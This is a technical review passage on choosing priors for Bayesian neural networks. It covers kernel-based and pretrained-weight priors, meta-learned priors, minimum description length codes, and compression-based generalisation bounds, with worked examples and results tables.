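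Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, avoid the problem by using a distance that compares only the means and second moments of the function values. They give every weight its own prior standard deviation and penalise these deviations so that many shrink towards zero. A weight whose standard deviation falls below a cutoff becomes an ordinary trained number. On standard tabular benchmarks, networks with about half of their weights treated this way did about as well as fully random ones, so a good prior over functions doesn't need to make every weight random.

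### Writing the kernel into the weight prior

Alberts and Bilionis skip the matching and write the Gaussian process into the density of the weights. Mercer's theorem splits a kernel into fixed patterns φ₁, φ₂, … with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, so that a draw from the process is a sum of the patterns with independent random coefficients. For Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, the patterns are sine waves, and the faster the wave, the smaller its variance. If cₙ(w) is the amount of pattern n in the function that a network with weights w computes, the Mercer prior has density proportional to

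exp( −½ · [ c₁(w)²/λ₁ + c₂(w)²/λ₂ + … ] ).

The density resembles the exponential of an L2 penalty, but the penalty applies to the function. With the Brownian variances, a coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the density by e^−0.3 if it is on the slowest wave and by e^−111 if it is on the tenth.

Each cₙ is an integral over all inputs, which takes a lot of computation to evaluate exactly. Alberts and Bilionis instead estimate the sum from a few randomly chosen patterns and two independent random batches of inputs. They multiply the averages from the two batches because squaring a single noisy average would give too large a value on average. They prove that the resulting estimate of the log density is unbiased, up to a constant that doesn't affect sampling, so they can use a standard sampler that tolerates noisy gradients.

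They do not prove that the sampled functions follow the target process. In a linear model whose weights are the coefficients themselves, the sampled functions follow it exactly, because each function has one weight setting. In a neural network, the density doesn't account for how many weight settings produce a function, so functions that occupy more volume in weight space get extra probability. The formula can also fail to define a distribution. For f(x) = abx, the density depends only on the product ab, so it stays the same when a is multiplied by a constant and b is divided by it, and its total mass is infinite. Limiting the size of the weights would fix this.

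Numerical results are encouraging in simple cases. Twenty patterns account for about 99% of the variance of Brownian motion, but networks sampled with 20 patterns lacked its fine detail. With 1,000 patterns and a wide hidden layer, a statistical test usually could not distinguish the networks' values at a given time from those of true Brownian motion, except near time zero.

Alberts and Bilionis also used the prior to encode knowledge about carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They gave the prior a rising straight line as its mean and waves with a period of roughly one year, then trained on four years of data and predicted the next two. The predictions kept the seasonal cycle. The comparison network had a standard Gaussian prior, but it also had three narrow hidden layers instead of one wide layer fed by sine and cosine waves. The experiment therefore shows that the prior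 can encode this knowledge, but not how much of the difference between the two networks' predictions is due to the prior.

### Learning a prior from related tasks

If nobody can state the right belief, other tasks may supply it. Suppose that four earlier tasks were all linear, with outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and their solutions were

(2.1, 1.9), (−1.9, −2.1), (0.9, 1.1) and (−1.1, −0.9).

The solutions have mean (0, 0). Averaging the squares and products gives a variance of 2.51 for each weight and a covariance of 2.49 between them. The solutions therefore vary a lot along the direction (1, 1) and very little perpendicular to it.

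A new task has a single noiseless example, the input (1, 0) with answer 3. This fixes w₁ = 3 but leaves w₂ undetermined. Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero, the best estimate of w₂ is 3 times the covariance of w₁ and w₂, divided by the variance of w₁. The remaining variance of w₂ is 2.51 − covariance²/2.51.

| Prior | Estimate of w₂ | Standard deviation | Error if the true weights are (3, 2.9) | Error if they are (3, −3) |
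|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, variance 2.51 | 0 | 1.58 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Learned covariance | 2.98 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 5.98 |

If the new task resembles the old ones, the learned prior reduces the error on the input (0, 1) from 2.9 to 0.08. Both priors have the same centre and the same variance for each weight, so the whole gain comes from the learned correlation between the weights. If the earlier solutions had instead been scattered evenly around (3, 3), learning the centre would have been enough. An isotropic prior centred there would give an estimate of 3, and a learned covariance would not improve it.

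If the second weight has the opposite sign in the new task, the learned prior doubles the error and is so narrow that the truth lies 30 standard deviations away. It then takes about 25 further examples with input (0, 1), each with noise of variance 1, to bring the estimate from 2.98 down to zero, halfway to the truth. Multiplying the learned covariance by 100 makes the prior easier to correct, and a single such example then moves the estimate to −1.8.

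Too few tasks cause a different problem. With only the first and third tasks, the estimated covariance is zero in every direction except along the line through their two solutions. The prior then fixes w₂ at 2.5 when w₁ = 3, and no later data can change this. In a network with a million weights, ten tasks can show variation in at most nine directions, so a learned covariance always needs some added variance in the rest.

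### Pretrained weights as a prior

The usual way to reuse a trained network is to start from its weights and continue training on the new task, with an L2 penalty that still pulls the weights towards zero. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, replace this penalty with a Gaussian prior taken from the old task:

1. Start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, train it a little longer on the same images, and save its weights at intervals.
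2. Use the average of the saved weights as the mean of the prior.
3. Build the covariance from the spread of the saved weights. Half of it is a separate variance for each weight, and the other half records a few directions in which many weights moved together.
4. Multiply the covariance by a factor of at least 1, chosen on held-out data from the new task.
5. Give the new final layer an isotropic Gaussian prior with mean zero, then find the MAP solution or sample the posterior.

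These saved weights all solve the same task, unlike the weights for the four linear tasks. Their spread shows where the loss on that task is flat, which may not match how solutions to different tasks vary. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked whether the directions carry over to another task by moving a pretrained network along the covariance's five leading directions. The test loss on CIFAR-10 rose much less than along random directions. However, a direction that affects neither task would also pass this test.

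With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they reported 73% accuracy for the MAP solution under the learned prior and 64% for ordinary transfer from pretrained weights. They also found that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the learned covariance consistently beat an isotropic one with the same mean, and that averaging over posterior draws helped further.

Most of the nine-point gain disappeared in a later study. In *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) used the same pretrained weights and covariance, but tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for every method and dataset size. Ordinary transfer then reached 80.9% with 1,000 images, an improvement they suspect came from the tuning. They also corrected the released code, which had scaled the two halves of the covariance differently and had applied ordinary weight decay on top of the learned prior.

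Their experiments also separate the effect of the prior's centre from the effect of its shape. All three methods in the table start training from the pretrained weights and look for the MAP solution. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training samples.

| Task | Training images | Centre at zero, isotropic | Pretrained centre, isotropic | Pretrained centre, learned shape |
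|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Flower species | 1,020 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Pet breeds | 370 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| Aircraft models | 1,000 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Aircraft models | 5,000 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 84.2 |

Moving the centre produced the only large gain, 10.7 points on aircraft with 1,000 images. The learned shape added between 1.6 and 2 points on pets and the two smaller CIFAR-10 sets, but slightly lowered accuracy in the other four rows. On skin lesion classification, both pretrained priors improved the usual score by only about one point with 1,000 images and barely changed it with 100.

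The table probably understates the value of the pretrained centre, because the networks with a zero-centred prior also benefit from starting at pretrained weights. In Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' experiments, networks with zero-mean priors and no pretraining performed worst. An exact posterior would not depend on where training starts, so the benefit of a pretrained starting point comes from the search rather than the prior.

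With one image per class, both pretrained priors did worse than the prior centred at zero on CIFAR-10, flowers and pets. On pets, the isotropic pretrained prior scored 7.0% and the prior centred at zero scored 17.3%. On aircraft, the pretrained priors were slightly ahead, but all three methods scored below 4%. These results may be weak evidence about the priors themselves, because Harvey and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images for tuning. With one image per class, the classes in that fifth had no images left for training.

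The shape they tested is also crude, since it records only five shared directions in a network with more than 23 million weights. They did not sample the posterior either, where the shape could matter more because it affects every draw and not only the peak.

### Learning a prior from many datasets

In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a weight prior from a collection of datasets, an approach called meta-learning. Each neuron's incoming weights have their own Gaussian prior, with a mean and a full covariance matrix. Training adjusts these means and covariances together with helper networks that make it quick to compute an approximate posterior for any dataset.

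The helper networks turn each training example into an artificial target and a noise level for every neuron. Given its inputs and these targets, fitting a neuron's weights is a small linear regression, so their posterior has an exact formula, as in the two-weight example. The method draws each layer's weights before computing the posterior for the next layer.

For each dataset, the objective is the sum of two terms. The first is the log probability the network assigns to held-out answers given the rest of the dataset. The second is a lower bound on the log evidence for that remaining data, which is higher when the prior fits the data and the posterior is accurate. Rochussen and Fortuin prove that, with unlimited datasets, maximising this objective directly targets good predictions, a faithful prior and an accurate posterior.

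They trained such priors on random step functions and sawtooth waves, among other examples. Draws from the learned priors looked almost the same as the real functions. A network can therefore produce sharply jagged or two-valued functions from purely Gaussian weights, without heavy tails, as long as the means and covariances are right.

They compared predictions from each learned prior with those from a standard zero-mean Gaussian whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider. They used three kinds of artificial function and one real problem, predicting rainfall around Switzerland with no measurements from Switzerland itself. Across 16 test datasets for each problem and six ways of approximating the posterior, the learned prior almost always gave better predictions. The results still varied considerably between approximations, so accurate inference matters even with a good prior. Training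 changes the prior's means and covariances together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the improvement.

Learned priors overfitted when there were few datasets to learn from. In one test, Rochussen and Fortuin used one dataset of male abalone, a kind of shellfish, and one of females to learn a prior for predicting age, then tested it on infants. A fully learned prior overfitted the two training datasets. Learning 80% of the prior, starting with the early layers, and leaving the rest as a standard Gaussian worked best. In a second test, on gene activity in cells, they had ten training datasets, and learning half of the prior worked best.

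With only one dataset, there are no related tasks to learn a prior from in this way. Rochussen and Fortuin regard choosing a good prior in that case as an unsolved problem.

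## Can a prior that rewards short descriptions select the generalising solution?

One old way to choose a prior without using related tasks is to give a hypothesis more probability the fewer bits it takes to write down. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a general learning method called minimum description length (MDL).

### Every prior is a code

Suppose four hypotheses have prior probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. A sender can name them with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. In general, a hypothesis with prior probability P costs

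−log₂ P bits,

rounded up to a whole number. The reverse also holds. In any code of this kind, the sum of 2^(−length) over all hypotheses is at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality, so we can use 2^(−length) as a prior. It follows that at most 2^k hypotheses can cost k bits or less, and no code makes everything cheap.

Once the receiver knows the hypothesis h, the sender can transmit the training labels in a further −log₂ p(labels | h) bits. The total is

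description length = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ p(labels | h).

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, note that minimising this total amounts to finding the MAP solution.

An isotropic Gaussian prior also defines a code for the weights. If we round weights to a fine grid, encoding a weight w takes w²/(2τ² ln 2) bits plus a constant, where τ is the prior's standard deviation. A weight of 3τ therefore takes 6.5 bits more than a weight of zero. Description-length priors differ from the Gaussian only in which weight settings they give shorter codes.

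The most general code encodes a function f as its shortest program, whose length in bits is the Kolmogorov complexity K(f). The corresponding prior probability of f is proportional to 2^(−K(f)). Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Because K is not computable, practical methods use weaker codes.

Short descriptions come with a guarantee. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state it for a learner that returns the cheapest rule that fits all n training examples. If that rule costs k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true risk is at most

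(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Buzaglo and colleagues' bound for random solutions has nearly the same form, with ln(1/p) in place of k ln 2. The guarantee holds for any code fixed in advance, but it is weak unless the code gives a good rule a short description.

A function can also have a short description because many weight settings compute it, as with the simplicity bias of random weights. A code that has to specify one particular setting can't use this to shorten the description. Classical MDL theory doesn't account for it either, because the theory assumes that different weights always give different predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* points out that the theory therefore does not apply to neural networks.

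### Small weights and simple weights

An L2 penalty is smaller for a weight of 0.02234 than for a weight of 0.1. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order by encoding each weight as a fraction, since 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1117/50000. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes the encoding in detail. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits, so 5 (101 in binary) becomes 1110101. The code for a weight is one bit for its sign, followed by the codes for its numerator and denominator.

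| Weight | Fraction | Squared weight | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02234 | 1117/50000 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 7 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 16,129 | 19 |

A small weight can hold a lot of information. In principle, a network could store 1,000 yes-or-no training labels as the binary digits of one weight between 0 and 1. The L2 penalty on that weight would be below 1, but the fraction code would need about 4,000 bits to describe it. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient training would probably never reach such a weight.

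Large round weights are the more practical case. An LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at each step, can count reliably only if its internal gates are almost fully open or shut, which requires large weights. Lan and colleagues built an LSTM by hand, with many weights set to 127, and it handles every string of the form aⁿbⁿ (a's followed by the same number of b's). They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The one with the lowest validation loss was correct up to n = 72 and scored 77.3% on strings with n up to 1,500.

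| Objective (lower is better) | Exact network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With an L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With an L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Of the three penalised objectives, only description length ranks the exact network first. Lan and colleagues also moved the exact network's weights along two random directions, and found that it had the lowest description length in the area they covered, but not the lowest L1 or L2 objective. This second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any network with round weights would pass it, whether or not the network was correct. A random step turns 127 into something like 126.734, which takes far more bits to encode.

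### Exact networks for six languages

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. The task is to predict the next symbol in a string, and a network is exact if it gives every possible symbol its true probability at every step. Three of the exact networks came from earlier work, and a fourth came from a search that used description length as its objective. Abudy and colleagues built the other two by hand.

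The networks are recurrent, with freely chosen units and connections. Their description length covers the number of units, the activation functions, the connections and the fraction-coded weights. This total jumps whenever a fraction changes, so it has no useful gradient, and Abudy and colleagues used a genetic search:

1. Start with a population of random networks and one copy of the exact network.
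2. Pick two networks at random and compare their scores on the objective.
3. Copy the better one with a random change to a unit, a connection, a weight or an activation function, and let the copy replace the worse one.
4. Repeat for up to 25,000 generations.

They ran the search with four objectives: description length, L1, L2, and training loss alone with a cap on network size. In a second experiment, every network started as a copy of the exact network, and the search could change only its weights and biases. The table shows the percentage by which the final test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

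| Language | Example | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | aaabbb | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aabbcc | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 (matched brackets) | (())() | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 (two kinds of bracket) | [()]() | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
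| Nested sums | ((1+1)+1) | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy English | dogs chase dogs | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

(A value can fall below zero because the test set is finite, and an inexact network may happen to put extra probability on the strings in it.)

The description-length objective did best on all six languages when the search could change the architecture. With a fixed architecture, the four objectives nearly tied on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, so much of L2's poor performance on these two languages came from structure added during the search. An L2 penalty barely increases when the search adds units with small weights. On Dyck-2 and toy English, L2 did badly whether or not the architecture was fixed.

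In the Dyck-2 result, minimising description length also favoured an inexact network. The original exact network took 579 bits to describe, and the weights-only search reduced this to 490 without harming its predictions. The architecture search found a 327-bit network that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total was 154 bits lower than that of the best exact network. On these figures, the exact network would have the lower total only with about 19 times as much training data.

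The third experiment used gradient descent, starting from exact weights, on the three languages whose exact networks have suitable activation functions. The test loss rose in every run. On Dyck-1 the gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. L1 and L2 inevitably move the weights somewhat, because they push every non-zero weight towards zero, as L2 did in the three-weight linear model. Abudy and colleagues tried only λ = 1, and the training loss also rose in five of the six penalised runs. The penalty was probably too strong, so these runs are poor evidence that L1 and L2 let networks memorise.

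All three experiments used a single random seed and started with a correct network, so they test whether an objective keeps a good solution, which is easier than finding one. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had already run the harder test in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, using a genetic search that started only from random networks. With 500 training strings, the search found networks with 100% accuracy on five languages, including aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1, and the paper proves that these networks stay correct on strings of any length. On Dyck-2, with 20,000 training strings, the best network reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the best conventional network.

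These figures are for the networks that did best on the test set. When Lan and colleagues chose networks by training score instead, accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ fell to 97.6%, so minimising description length does not rule out overfitting. The conventional networks also had fixed architectures and learned by gradient descent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the search method.

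### A mixture prior that gradients can train

Genetic search is far too slow for large networks, so a practical description-length prior needs a smooth density. In 1992 Nowlan and Hinton proposed soft weight-sharing, which replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians. Training adjusts the centre, width and mixing proportion of each Gaussian along with the network's weights, and the weights gather around a few common values. Ullrich and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 to compress networks.

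If the peaks are very narrow, encoding a weight at a peak with share π takes −log₂ π bits. For example, if 90% of a million weights sit at 0, 5% at 1 and 5% at −1, encoding them takes an average of 0.57 bits per weight, or about 570,000 bits in all, compared with 32 million bits at ordinary 32-bit precision.

Shaw and colleagues use a variational version, in which each weight has its own distribution instead of a single value. The penalty on the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions and the mixture prior. A weight that the network doesn't need can keep its prior distribution, which adds nothing to the penalty.

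A weight that stores one yes-or-no choice in its sign takes fewer bits to describe under a prior with several peaks than under a single Gaussian. With narrow peaks at −1 and 1, it takes exactly one bit. With a single Gaussian prior, the weight's distribution has to lie mostly on one side of zero, and the number of bits depends on how reliable the sign must be. An error rate of one in a thousand requires at least 1.7 bits, and one in a billion requires at least 2.6.

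Shaw and colleagues use this property to prove that transformers, the networks behind language models, have mixture priors whose shortest total description is asymptotically no longer than that of any other two-part code, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. The proof sets a transformer's weights so that it simulates a general-purpose computer. The program is stored in the weights of some extra input tokens, at one bit per weight, and unused program positions add nothing to the description length. All remaining weights add a fixed amount. The construction reuses the same weights in every layer, so a longer computation does not need a longer description.

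The theorem holds in the limit of unlimited layers and input length, and the constant may be enormous for a real network and dataset. It concerns the lowest possible description length and does not show that training can reach it. Compressing the training labels optimally also does not guarantee correct answers on a different kind of input.

### A good solution that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture prior on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. They trained transformers with 42 layers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. For comparison, they set the weights of one network so that it implements a known algorithm, which reads through the string and flips a stored bit at every 1.

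| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Cost of training labels (bits) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Training loss alone | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective is about 3,200 times lower for the solution set by hand than for the one that training found, and only the hand-set solution generalises to longer strings. The objective therefore ranks these two solutions correctly, and the optimiser is at fault. Replacing Adam with plain SGD gave a worse result, 49.6% on longer strings. Some other network could still have a lower objective than the hand-set one and be wrong on longer strings, since a known solution gives only an upper limit on the minimum.

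To see what goes wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to copy four binary digits, using a mixture of three Gaussians as the prior. Training from random weights gave a total of 337 bits at best, while setting the weights by hand gave 99. The three Gaussians learned in training had merged into one broad peak, whereas the hand-set solution used separate, narrow peaks.

A plausible reason for this collapse is that random starting weights follow a single bell-shaped distribution, which the mixture fits best with one broad peak. That peak pulls every weight towards the centre and none towards a shared value such as 1 or −1, so the prior acts like an ordinary Gaussian and no clusters form. Shaw and colleagues consider the collapse only a possible cause of the problem, and suggest trying optimisers that discourage it.

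A weak optimiser can also help. Abudy and colleagues argue that ordinary training may generalise precisely because gradient descent never fully minimises the training loss, and that doing so would lead to complete overfitting. They consider this no substitute for a better objective. In practice today, though, an objective whose good minima are out of reach is not obviously better than a flawed one with an optimiser that tends to stop at solutions that generalise.

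### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

Even a learner that always finds the shortest rule fitting its data could pick the wrong one. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that sees every string of 0s and 1s up to length four and must accept those with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings can be shorter than one that counts, and in that case the learner picks the list and rejects every longer string. If the training strings went up to length 40, the list would have 20 entries and 420 digits, and the counting rule would probably be shorter.

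The guarantee for short rules covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't help here. Yang and colleagues also trained transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. Some could read all the previous working, while others could read only the current subproblem. Both kinds got at least 99.6% of answers right when the working was at most as long as in training. When it was 25% to 50% longer, accuracy fell to 24.5% for those that read everything but stayed at 99.3% for those that read only the subproblem. The transformers learned by gradient descent, so nobody knows whether the failing ones had found the shortest rule. But restricting what the network could read worked, and as a prior, this restriction gives zero probability to any rule that uses anything outside the current subproblem.

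The choice of code matters in the same way. Lan and colleagues assign 0 bits to a linear activation function, 4 to a ReLU and 8 to a step function, values they set by hand. For Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues added multiplication units and a modulo-3 function, which the known exact network uses. All the objectives had the same additions, so the comparison between them is fair, but a learner facing a new task would not have this help. In theory, switching between general-purpose codes changes every description length by at most a constant. However, the exact network for aⁿbⁿ takes only 139 bits to describe, so a constant of a hundred bits could easily change which network has the shortest description.

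### How far trained networks compress

Nobody has yet trained a large network from scratch with one of these priors and shown better generalisation. Ordinary large networks do provide indirect evidence, because they have short descriptions, and the PAC-Bayes bound links description length to generalisation. For a single network described in k bits, the Kullback–Leibler term in the bound is k ln 2. With 50,000 training examples, a description of 10,000 bits puts the bound on test error 26 percentage points above the training error. Without compression, ten million weights at 32 bits each would add about 4,700 points, which makes the bound useless.

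Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compress a network while training it:

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, which the receiver can recreate from a shared seed.
2. Set the weights to θ₀ + Pz, where z is a much shorter list of numbers, and train only z.
3. Round each entry of z to one of a few values, and learn these values during training too.
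4. Give the commonest values the shortest codewords.

The resulting bounds guarantee an error of at most 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet, compared with 90%, 90% and 99.9% for uniform guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had reached 96.5% on ImageNet and described its bounds as far from tight, which is still true of the newer ImageNet bound. Lotfi and colleagues also found that shuffling the images' pixels made the networks harder to compress, which supports a link between short descriptions and structure in the data.

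They obtained a much lower error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 by first fitting the prior to part of the training data. But they found that testing such a prior on the remaining data gives about as good a guarantee. The low bound therefore comes from held-out accuracy and explains little, so they consider priors chosen without the data more informative.

*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, argues that a tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation. In its tests, the complexity term in these bounds hardly changed with the number of training examples, although more data normally improves a network. Compressed networks also make more training errors than the originals, so the bound may reflect the compression method more than the original network. Lotfi and colleagues trained their networks to be compressible. Their results show that compressible solutions exist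 and that gradient descent can find them in a small random subspace, but not that ordinary training tends to find them.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid compressing the weights at all. They describe a "student" language model through the data that trained it:

1. The student generates numbered batches of text from a shared random seed.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, selects a batch in such a way that the selected text follows the teacher's own distribution.
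3. The sender transmits the number of that batch, and the student trains on it.
4. They repeat this until training ends.

The receiver can replay the whole process without the teacher. The length of each message is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. If the student gives two possible next words 50% each and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%, the choice adds about 0.03 bits, whereas spelling out the teacher's word would take 0.97 bits.

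For language models with the best balance of size and training data for their computing budget, the code takes about one bit per weight, compared with up to four for the best methods that round trained weights. At equal loss, larger models have shorter codes, so the number of weights is a poor guide to complexity. The code also gives the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of weights. However, its length depends on the training algorithm, because a model has a short code if a student model can reach it by gradient descent with little guidance. The code measures how simple trained models are, but it does not provide a density over weights that could replace the Gaussian.

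*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates description length from the training run. The method encodes each block of training labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, adds up the bits, and subtracts the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final network. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this difference correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.25 or less for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights.

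They prove that, on average, this difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a condition they cannot check directly. Qiu and colleagues regard the same subtraction as a heuristic, because it provides no way to transmit the model in that number of bits. The high correlation is also less surprising than it sounds, because each block is new to the network that encodes it, so the sum largely measures how well the network predicts unseen examples.
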